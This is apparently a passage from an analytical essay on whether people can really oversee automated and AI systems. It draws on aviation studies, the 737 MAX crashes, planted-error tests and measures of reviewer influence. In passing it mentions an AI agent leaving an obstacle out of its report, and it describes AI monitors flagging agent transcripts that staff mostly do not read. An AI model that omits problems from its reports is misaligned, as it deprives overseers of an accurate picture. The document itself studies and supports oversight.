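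Nine of the ten pilots who received a suggestion explored more than one general direction. But several of them drew a western route, noticed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's route by default, without considering that the forecast for the storms on either side might be wrong. One told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had picked.

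The first case helps explain this. All 30 pilots went north of a storm, and all their routes were reasonable. The ten who had to draw a route chose it one leg at a time. At one point, they had to zoom in and decide whether to turn back towards the destination or stay north a little longer. They could see that the shorter leg passed close to the storm, and many wondered aloud whether the storm might move further than forecast. Six of the ten took a wider route. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

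Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The tool's design affected which pictures a pilot looked at and which questions he thought of. The researchers had made the same oversight, since they hadn't predicted that pilots drawing their own routes would give the first storm more room. They recommend that designers predict behaviour scenario by scenario and test the predictions on real users.

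The pilots in the third group, not the computer, were in control. They had the time, information and tools to choose the western route, and six of the ten avoided the bad one. The user of Woods's consultant does not have that kind of control. The computer probably had considerable influence on the pilots who chose badly, but it had no goal of sending them between two storms. An investigator would want to know who decided that the program should treat forecasts as certain and offer its route first. She could easily overlook those decisions if she asked only whether the pilot was free to refuse.

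*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports on three designs of a flight-planning tool, studied with 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. The pilots were probably the same ones, so the dispatchers are the main addition. The paper concludes that if the computer makes a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation, it can change how they assess the situation and compare the options. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. This is a problem for designers who keep a person "in the loop" to catch the computer's mistakes, because the suggestion may already have affected that person's judgement.

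### Critiquing against recommending

Woods described two ways to build systems that help users solve a problem themselves. One is a graphic display that lets the user see the problem and work on it directly. In the other, which engineers call critiquing, the user works out a solution first, and the program then points out an unmet requirement, a likely side effect or a fact she may have missed. The user frames the problem and asks most of the questions, so she can compare the machine's comments with her own reasoning.

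*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes a test of a critiquing program with laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood. An undetected antibody can cause a patient to react badly to a transfusion. One group solved four cases with the program and the other without computer help. The group with the program made fewer misdiagnoses, a difference extremely unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.000005).

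The program's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the cases. Even there, its users tended to do better than the unaided group, although Guerlain and colleagues report this only as a trend. They attribute it to users doing the task themselves, which let the program check a person's reasoning for errors and gave the person a basis for judging the program's reasoning.

This is good evidence that critiquing can help, but it doesn't show that critiquing is better than recommending. The comparison group had no computer help, so a recommending program might also have beaten it. The flight-planning study compared people who received an early suggestion with people who did not, but none of its designs critiqued a pilot's plan. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for having people do their own work before they get the machine's opinion. They don't show how much of the benefit comes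 from the critique and how much from doing the work first.

Pilots who planned routes without the computer's suggestions also sometimes chose badly. In the third flight-planning case, one such pilot chose the bad eastern route because he picked each leg without comparing the whole route with a western one. Another flew so far around the storms that he used 24 per cent more fuel than necessary. In the second case, all ten pilots in the automatic group went north of a storm, but four of the ten who drew their own routes went south into a headwind, which added about eight minutes.

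A designer has to weigh these mistakes against each other. If the small samples gave the true rates, the automatic suggestion saves 4 pilots in 10 from a slow route when the computer is right, and leads an extra 3 in 10 onto a dangerous route when it is wrong. If the dangerous route is 100 times as bad as the slow one, the suggestion does more harm than good once the computer is wrong in more than about 1 case in 76. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 1 case in 9. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why a designer can't choose between arrangements based on the machine's accuracy alone.

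Layton and colleagues suggest one intermediate design, in which the computer could display the best route on each side of a storm so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They warn that the pilot may fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. The computer would still generate the options, which is one of the upstream decisions on the analyst's map.

Critiquing programs also influence people in ways that a record of accepted and rejected comments would miss. *The Cognitive Ergonomics of Knowledge-Based Design Support Systems* describes four professional designers who used one to plan telephone-based services. The program often affected their work indirectly, because they anticipated its criticism. The double bind can return if a manager requires staff to justify every comment they ignore.

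### From rule-based systems to current AI

The programs in these studies followed rules or optimised a route within a narrow task, and some of their weaknesses came from that technology. Woods's consultant could ask only the questions its designers had provided for, and a user could not easily tell it about something unusual. Users can describe such things to a current AI model in ordinary language. The model can also answer the questions Woods expected a good adviser to handle, such as what would happen if the user tried something else, or what side effects a plan might have.

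A person who uses a current AI model can often direct the conversation, but an employer can take that ability away by putting the model behind a form. If the benefit office replaced its scoring program with a far more capable model, and the clerk still saw only a recommendation and a button, Woods's description would fit her job just as well. She would have fewer bad answers to filter out, but she might also get less practice at recognising them. Woods asked in 1985 how users would keep the expertise they need for filtering if the machine did most of the problem solving.

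The pilots' behaviour depended less on the old technology. They examined the weather less critically when they had a finished route in front of them, and this could happen however the computer had produced the route, so it is reasonable to expect the order of work to matter with current AI too. The effect could be smaller if a model's advice includes a note of its uncertainty, which the flight-planning computer's did not, or larger if the advice comes with a fluent argument in which the reader finds nothing to question.

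Explanations from language models also need more caution than those from rule-based systems, which could list the rules that led to a solution. A language model explains an answer by generating more text, which may be persuasive without accurately describing how the model arrived at the answer. A clerk who finds such an explanation sensible has not necessarily checked the decision.

With current AI, whether the tool critiques or recommends often depends on how people use it. One clerk may paste an applicant's file into it and ask whether to refuse the claim. Her colleague may read the file, write down a decision with reasons and then ask what he has overlooked. Both have the same software and formal authority, so an analyst has to find out whether the person's judgement or the model's came first. Early notes of the kind Ru recommends, a log of the conversation or an hour sitting beside each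 of them can help. The analyst should also check whether the colleague has time to revise his decision after reading the model's comments, since the clerk's two minutes per case would not be enough.

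## Checking whether the operator can see, redirect and stop the machine

A person who disagrees with a machine needs some way to act on the disagreement. To find out whether she has one, an analyst can pick a particular moment, such as the last minute before a refusal letter leaves the office, and ask four questions about it:

- Can the operator tell what the machine is doing and what it will do next?
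- Can she change what it is doing without shutting it off?
- Can she overpower it or stop it?
- Can she do so before the harm occurs?

An operator's ability to see, redirect or stop the machine can change within minutes, even though her rank and the rules stay the same. She may also have one of these abilities without the others. For example, the benefit clerk can stop a letter by not signing it, but she can't correct the mistyped income and have the program score the application again.

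Most of the evidence comes from airline cockpits, where computers took over much of the flying during the 1980s.

### "What is it doing now?"

Observability is how well an operator can tell what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability is how easily she can change what it is doing without shutting it off. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) extends a list of pilots' questions begun by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener. The question "What is it doing now?" is about observability, while the complaint "I know there is some way to get it to do what I want" is about directability.

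Poor observability leads to automation surprises, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect and she notices only from the result. For example, an aircraft may fly straight through the altitude where the crew expected it to level off. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered such misunderstandings when the aircraft behaved strangely, rather than from their displays, and by then they might have little time to recover.

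The displays often contained the information. Small text labels showed the autopilot's mode, which determines how it responds to a pilot's commands, but one pilot remarked that you could miss a change unless you stared at the labels. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguish observability from the presence of data. They would test a set of displays by checking whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for.

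Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots in a simulator would notice a change in descent mode. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in a mode where the pilot sets the angle of descent. During one approach, an experimenter triggered a different mode, which controls the rate of descent, and the aircraft began descending much too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice before the aircraft was well off its intended path. The same confusion had contributed to a crash three years earlier. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, recounts that the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to descend at an angle of about three degrees. Because the rate-of-descent mode was active, the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the ground several miles short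 of the runway.

In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Woods and Sarter (1997) examined whether A320 pilots had difficulties similar to those found in earlier studies of less automated aircraft. They collected pilots' accounts of automation surprises and asked how they monitored the aircraft. Such accounts can show what kinds of surprises occur, but not how often. They also observed crews flying complete missions in an A320 simulator. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and crews seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more without instructions and its parts were more closely linked.

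Olson describes the same shift across cockpit automation generally. Pilots make fewer wrong control inputs than they used to, but more often fail to act when they should. One reason is that they no longer scan all their instruments, but check the ones that would confirm what they expect. This works badly when the machine does more than they asked. On some aircraft, for example, entering a new landing runway also deletes the altitude limits the pilot had programmed for the descent. Pilots don't expect the deletion, so they often don't look for it.

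When pilots do notice a problem, they may not know how to redirect the machine. Woods and Sarter heard of pilots who persisted too long with a mode that wasn't working. If asked why he hadn't turned it off, such a pilot might say he had been trying to get it to do what he had programmed. Woods and Sarter consider it a poor arrangement for the person to take over, as designers often propose, because the person loses the machine's help while the situation is getting worse. In some conditions, such as landing in very poor visibility, a pilot can't safely fly by hand.

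The operator may also take over too late. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew until it reaches the limit of its authority. The crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human copilot would probably have mentioned the growing effort, but automation can hide it, much as an AI agent may leave an obstacle out of its report. In 1998 Woods and Sarter recommended that displays show when automation is having trouble, when it is near its limits and when two parties are competing for control of the same flight surface. They added that a sound for every automatic movement would probably be too much, because crews also have to deal with distracting signals and false alarms.

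An operator who can't see what the machine is doing may be unable to use a working off switch. In April 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The autopilot raised the nose while the pilots pushed on the controls to keep descending. According to Olson, the design at the time did not let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. They could have disengaged it, but they didn't work out what it was doing. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

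### Approving each step

Designers might try to prevent surprises by making the machine wait for approval before each action, as at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Aviation researchers call this management by consent, and in principle it gives the pilot complete authority.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots can use this authority. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others the automation proposed an inappropriate way to carry out a reasonable instruction.

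The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not block the proposed actions. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do.

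Suppose the clerk's signature on a refusal also cancelled the applicant's local tax discount. She might check the refusal carefully without thinking to look for the cancellation, yet the office's records would show that she had approved both. An analyst who wants to know whether she controlled the cancellation has to find out what the screen showed her when she signed and whether she had any reason to expect the discount to be cancelled.

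### Complacent pilots or poor coordination

Researchers disagree about why people miss these things. Parasuraman and Manzey's model emphasises complacency, in which the pilot trusts the automation too much, stops checking and loses track of what is happening. Rankin, Woltjer and Field's model concerns how a crew makes sense of a complicated situation. A pilot interprets what he sees according to his current understanding, and is surprised once the two differ too much. The second model fits the view that thinking is distributed across people and machines, so that a surprise is a breakdown in their coordination rather than one person's lapse.

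De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, compared the two accounts using questionnaires from 200 airline pilots, mainly recruited in the Netherlands, with a median of 7,500 flying hours. The survey asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described an event. De Boer and Dekker estimated that each pilot has about three such surprises a year. Nine in ten of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged an aircraft.

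The study tested three points on which the two accounts differ. Under the complacency account, a surprise may sharply reduce pilots' trust in the automation, an alarm or a colleague will usually reveal the problem, and excessive trust will be a leading cause. Under the distributed account, trust need not fall, pilots will often notice the problem themselves, and poor knowledge of the automation will be the main cause.

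Of the 180 pilots, 106 (59 per cent) reported no change in trust, and only 17 (9 per cent) rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. Among the 176 who answered the question about discovery, 89 per cent had noticed the surprise themselves, 7 per cent had learned of it from an alerting system and 5 per cent from the other pilot. Pilots could choose more than one cause, and 63 per cent chose "system malfunction", 24 per cent wrong manual input and 19 per cent lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results favoured the distributed account.

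The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The survey could only cover surprises that pilots knew about, and its opening question selected moments when the pilot had exclaimed at the machine, so we learn little from the fact that most had noticed the event themselves. Pilots may also be unaware of their own complacency or reluctant to report it, and De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports could have biased the results on trust. The complacency model predicts only that one bad experience *may* reduce trust considerably, and 41 per cent of the pilots did report some reduction. The paper's significance tests show that the answers were not spread evenly across the options, but neither account predicts an even spread.

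The paper's figures on causes also need care, because they do not all use the same base. The 12 per cent for excessive trust is 38 mentions out of 315 reasons, while the 63 per cent for malfunction is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, excessive trust comes to 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, as seems likely, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

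De Boer and Dekker's conclusion therefore depends on how they interpreted "system malfunction". They took most of these answers to mean that the pilot had misunderstood equipment that was working properly, because certified aircraft systems rarely break or behave in ways their designers didn't intend. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not check it in the survey. Without it, the most common answer doesn't clearly support either account.

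Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, provide better evidence that misunderstanding is common. They asked airline pilots to explain events in which properly functioning automation had surprised a crew, and analysed 178 questionnaires. 83 per cent of the pilots gave only sound explanations when the aircraft overshot the radio beam that marks the line of the runway, which can also happen when a pilot flies by hand. Only 29 per cent did so when the aircraft failed to follow a change of runway, and 21 per cent when it missed an altitude restriction during a computer-calculated descent. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training explained the differences between pilots.

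These results fit the distributed account fairly well, because pilots struggled most where the calculations were hidden. But they don't establish that the pilots in De Boer and Dekker's survey were wrong to report malfunctions. Lack of knowledge, like complacency, can also be one person's shortcoming. To show that the problem lay in coordination, an investigator would need evidence that the cockpit or the training made the automation hard to understand.

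### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Equipment malfunctioned in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) explains that Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, placed further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing wanted regulators to certify the MAX as a version of the existing 737, which would save time and pilot training. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like the earlier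 aircraft.

MCAS relied on a vane that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The MAX had a vane on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could push the nose down for about ten seconds and start again five seconds later, as long as that vane indicated too high an angle.

In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the crew's point of view. The left sensor gave wrong readings from the start. At liftoff, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking throughout the flight. Other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed on speed and altitude. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding.

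The crew then retracted the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. Nobody had told them that this allowed MCAS to operate. After MCAS first pushed the nose down, the captain ordered the flaps partly extended again. Leaving them extended would have kept MCAS off, and the flight could have landed safely. But the flaps went back up, and the published cockpit transcript contains no discussion of why. The crew had a decisive influence on the outcome but did not control it, because they didn't know that leaving the flaps out would prevent the dive.

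Pulling back on the column did not help much either. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, pulling back trips a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the motor. Boeing had disabled this switch whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was designed to work when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back therefore stopped one kind of fault but not the other, and the pilot had no way of telling which he was facing.

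The captain could still move the stabiliser with a thumb switch on the column. MCAS moved it faster than he could, but using the switch interrupted MCAS, and he restored the aircraft's balance after each of 21 activations. He never mentioned what he was doing. Then he handed control to the first officer, who did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta on its previous flight, with the same continuous shaking. They did not know about MCAS, but they stopped it using the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and landed safely. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the official Indonesian investigation, which listed the failure to record this in the aircraft's log among nine contributing factors. With a proper record, the next crew might have recognised the problem.

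By the time of the Ethiopian flight, pilots had heard of MCAS, and the recommended response was to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. (Curran and colleagues mistakenly write that the original design had no switch for cutting the power.) But at high speed, the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. To move the stabiliser, the crew had to switch the motor back on, which allowed MCAS to restart.

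| At the critical moments, could the crew... | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|
| see what the machine was doing? | No. They did not know that MCAS existed. | In part. They had reason to suspect MCAS, but no display identified it. |
| change it without shutting it off? | Only briefly, with the thumb switch. | Only while the motor had power, when MCAS could also restart. |
| overpower or stop it? | Not with the column. The cut-out switches would have stopped it. | The cut-out switches stopped it but left them with a wheel they could not turn. |
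| do so in time? | Yes, 21 times, but not after the handover. | No. |

### The choices made before take-off

Other people had settled most of these answers years earlier. According to Curran and colleagues, Boeing at first let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when a second measurement also indicated an extreme manoeuvre. After finding problems in low-speed tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and dropped the requirement for the second measurement. They also report that Boeing did not notify the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of this change and left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

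In 2015 a Boeing employee who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept MCAS dependent on one sensor. An alert meant to show when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, but the FAA learned of it only afterwards.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Lion Air 610, separately analyses how quickly Boeing expected crews to recognise and respond to a fault. Boeing had followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* puts the actual time at about eight seconds. The article adds that Boeing had expected pulling on the column to be enough, but in a later simulator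 test the column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that these assumptions, together with the repeated activations, were wrong and inconsistent with Boeing's rating of the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating affects how much protection against failure a design needs.

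People at Boeing and the FAA could have changed the number of sensors, the repeated activation, the manuals or the three-second assumption, but the crews could not. The Lion Air captain had real but temporary control over the aircraft's pitch, and no control over whether one faulty vane could keep pushing the nose down.

Official investigators do not fully agree about the second crash. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a wrong sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and it later published further objections to several findings (NTSB, 2023). An investigator has to take these objections seriously when deciding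 how much the crew could have done, which is a separate question from how much to blame them, but the objections don't change who chose to rely on a single sensor.

Boeing's redesign addressed several of the crews' difficulties. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per event, and a pilot can always counter it with the control column. Curran and colleagues object that both sensors could be wrong in the same way, and that a pilot with the final say may stall the aircraft. They propose software that follows either the pilot or MCAS, depending on the situation, and report that it did better in simulations than either of Boeing's versions.

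The proposal might prevent some crashes, but it would also make observability more important. A pilot would have to know both what MCAS was doing and which of his commands the software would accept. The people who wrote the rules for choosing between the pilot and the software would hold much of the control.

### What counts as "the automation"

After the crashes, many people said that the automation had not failed. This was true in the narrow sense that the software received a reading indicating a dangerously high angle and did what Boeing had designed it to do. Woods and Sarter had heard designers defend earlier aircraft in much the same way, saying that the system "performed as designed".

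This defence counts only the control software as "the automation" and leaves out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening. Boeing's engineers had drawn the same boundary during development, which made the fault easier to overlook. An analyst who includes the sensor and the crew can see that one bad reading would set off a series of dives and that the pilots who had to correct them might not know what was causing them.

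The 737 MAX therefore counts in favour of treating people and machines as one system, because a narrower analysis missed the fault.

Woods and Sarter caution that nothing improves if investigators merely replace pilot error with designer error, since an accident has several contributors and each is necessary. An investigator can accept this and still record who was able to change each contributor. She would lose that information if she adopted their description of accidents that "go sour", in which "the human-automation team manages the situation" from a minor problem into a serious one. Lion Air 610 partly fits this pattern, since it began with one faulty sensor and the crew could have recovered. But the captain spent much of the flight undoing what the software did, and calling the two a team would hide that.

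## Measuring how far the person changes the outcome

A person with the time, information and means to overrule a machine may still change very little, perhaps because she seldom disagrees with it. An analyst has to look at outcomes to find this out. The obvious first measure is how often the person and machine together get the right answer, which is also how they are judged when treated as one system.

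That figure doesn't show who contributed what. Suppose the benefit office's program gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, both alone and with the clerk. The clerk may have approved every decision the program made, so that removing her would change no outcomes. She may have corrected 20 errors and spoiled 20 correct answers, so that removing her would change 40. Or she may have ignored the program, getting right the 50 cases it got wrong and making 50 mistakes in cases it got right, so that removing her would change 100.

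### Comparing the pair with each member

It helps to know how well the person and the machine each do alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled over 100 experiments that compared people, AI and the two combined. They expressed differences in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Combining the two improved performance where people were better than the AI, and reduced it where the AI was better.

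*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that these experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, and that those from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Most of them also tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their data from October 2026 cover 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong, but the pattern matches their earlier one.

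The gain of 0.53 does not show that the people contributed anything, because someone who only copies a more accurate machine will also beat her own unaided score. To rule this out, a researcher needs the machine's score when it works alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included it.

Cases where the pair does worse than the machine alone are better evidence of human influence. If a person reviews the answers of a machine that outperforms her, the pair can do worse than the machine only if she changed some of its answers, mostly for the worse.

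These averages may also understate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in the original meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little help to learn, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. Studies that gave such help had somewhat better results, though the paper calls this finding tentative. A benefit clerk who never hears which refusals an appeals officer reversed is in much the same position as most participants.

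### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of machine outputs that the person rejects or changes. It measures what she does, but not whether she was right.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Two reviewers, Maria and Tom, each check all 1,000 and override 20, so both have an override rate of 2 per cent. Maria overrides only wrong outputs. Tom picks his 20 at random, and because 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong, he can expect to correct one error.

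| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 20 (40%) | about 1 (2%) |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | about 19 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 30 | about 68 |

Without a reviewer, 50 decisions would be wrong, so the office would make fewer errors without Tom. Overriding more often would not make him more useful. If he overrode 200 outputs at random, he would catch about 10 errors and spoil about 190 correct decisions.

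A low override rate can also be a good sign. If the AI had made only 20 errors, Maria's 2 per cent would be a perfect record. A reviewer may also influence the program without overriding it, if its developers know what she tends to reject and adjust the program to avoid it. Approval rates for AI agents and approval times in military targeting have the same weakness, because neither shows how many bad proposals the person would have stopped.

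### Planting errors

To calculate Maria's 40 per cent, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, and in everyday work usually nobody does. A planted-error test solves this by using cases with known answers. The tester replaces some of the machine's outputs with wrong ones, mixes them with correct ones, and counts how many of the wrong outputs the person catches. She also has to count false alarms (correct outputs that the person rejects), because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

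Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran such a test in *EduPanel*, using an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. Of these, 26 were suitable for the analysis. The researchers warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

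The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors, meaning they clearly disagreed with the score, and rejected 10 per cent of the correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those four points off.

Dong and colleagues observe that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. That was usually the right response in this design, because the experts had already given their own scores and could reject a wrong AI score by leaving theirs alone. Where the AI's score was a planted error, they revised about 66 of their 312 scores, and only about 11 of those revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one. The errors therefore did much less damage than you would expect from a catch rate of 44 per cent. The benefit clerk has no score of her own, so if she notices a bad refusal and does nothing, the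 letter goes out. A test of her work should therefore count the letters she stops as well as the errors she notices.

Doctors in another test caught fewer errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors, and about the same share of the omissions.

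*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much wrong advice reduces people's accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

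These catch rates all depend on which errors the testers chose and how often they planted them. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong, and people may behave differently when errors are rare. Dong and colleagues left out errors that an expert could not have spotted from the video. Yet one of their videos contained a real mistake about when cells copy their DNA. All 12 experts missed it when they scored the video unaided, but the AI flagged it.

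A catch rate also covers only the cases that reach the person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that each week at Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work and staff read about 50. Even a reader who caught every problem in those 50 would have no direct effect on the rest.

### A detector followed by a person

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines pick out faint signals, separates two factors that affect the share of real signals a detector catches. Sensitivity is how well the detector tells a real signal from everything else. The response criterion is how much evidence it needs before it reacts. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may have high sensitivity but too low a criterion.

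Woods noted in 1985 that the same two quantities describe a person filtering a machine's answers. The person's sensitivity is their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and their criterion is how much evidence they need before rejecting one. Tom has no sensitivity, since he rejects 2 per cent of wrong outputs and 2 per cent of correct ones. The experts who caught 44 per cent of errors with 10 per cent false alarms had a sensitivity of about 1.1, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 3 is very good. If a manager tells Tom to be more vigilant, Tom may only lower his criterion. He would then reject more outputs, both correct and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart.

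Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to the arrangement that Woods drew on in his article, in which a person checks an automatic detector's alarms. The person and the detector both work from imperfect information, some of which they share. Engineers usually choose the criterion that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms when the detector works alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this criterion is not the best one for the pair. They concluded that designers could greatly improve performance by adjusting the detector to suit the person's workload.

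Their analysis also showed that an alarm quickly loses its value as evidence if the machine is biased for or against raising it, even if the machine is very sensitive. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used two simulated machines that illustrate this. Both inspect factory items and are equally good at telling defective items from intact ones, but one has a much lower criterion for raising an alarm. For 1,000 items, 400 of them defective, their figures work out as follows:

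| | Neutral machine | Machine biased towards alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for defective items | 348 | 398 |
| Alarms for intact items | 78 | 390 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 51% |
| Share of "all clear" signals that are correct | 91% | 99% |

If an inspector knows that 40 per cent of items are defective, an alarm from the neutral machine raises the probability that an item is defective to 82 per cent, while an alarm from the biased machine raises it only to 51 per cent. With the biased machine, she therefore has to rely mostly on her own inspection of the item.

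But if she examines only the items that set off an alarm, the neutral machine lets past 52 defective items that she can't catch, however skilled she is. With the biased machine she would miss only two, but she would have to examine 788 items. Whoever sets the criterion therefore decides how much an inspector can contribute. The benefit office's threshold of 60 points is also such a criterion. If the manager raised it to 70, the program would score applicants exactly as before, but a mark for refusal would be weaker evidence that someone should not get the benefit.

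### What the machine leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a single number for the person's share in the outcome. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and something certain has an entropy of zero. Their measure is:

ResQu = H(outcome, given the machine's part) ÷ H(outcome)

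The person's score is the share of the total uncertainty about the outcome that remains once an observer knows what information the machine had, how it analysed that information and what it chose. The person scores 0 if the machine's part completely determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the machine.

Suppose a machine recommends yes and no equally often, and a person follows it 90 per cent of the time in both cases. Half the outcomes are then yes, so the total uncertainty is one bit. An observer who knows the recommendation still has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the person override it. The entropy of her choice given the recommendation is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so she scores 0.47. If she follows the machine 99 per cent of the time, she scores about 0.08. Both scores are well above the override rates of 10 and 1 per cent because an observer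 cannot predict when she will override the machine.

Someone who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets the highest possible ResQu score, 1, because the coin settles every case. Yet she cannot make a correct decision on purpose. ResQu therefore measures influence rather than control. Maria and Tom would both score about 0.14 if their overrides were split evenly between yes and no, although only Maria can tell which outputs are wrong.

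A low score can mislead too. An expert might work through every case herself and always agree with a machine that is always right. She would score 0, the same as a colleague who signs without reading, because ResQu counts only what the person adds beyond the machine. A planted-error test would tell the two apart.

Douer and Meyer partly answer the coin-tosser objection. When they use the model to predict a score, they assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of all her information. She would ignore the machine only if it added nothing to her own judgement, so a high predicted score does reflect ability. The objection still applies to scores calculated from what people actually do.

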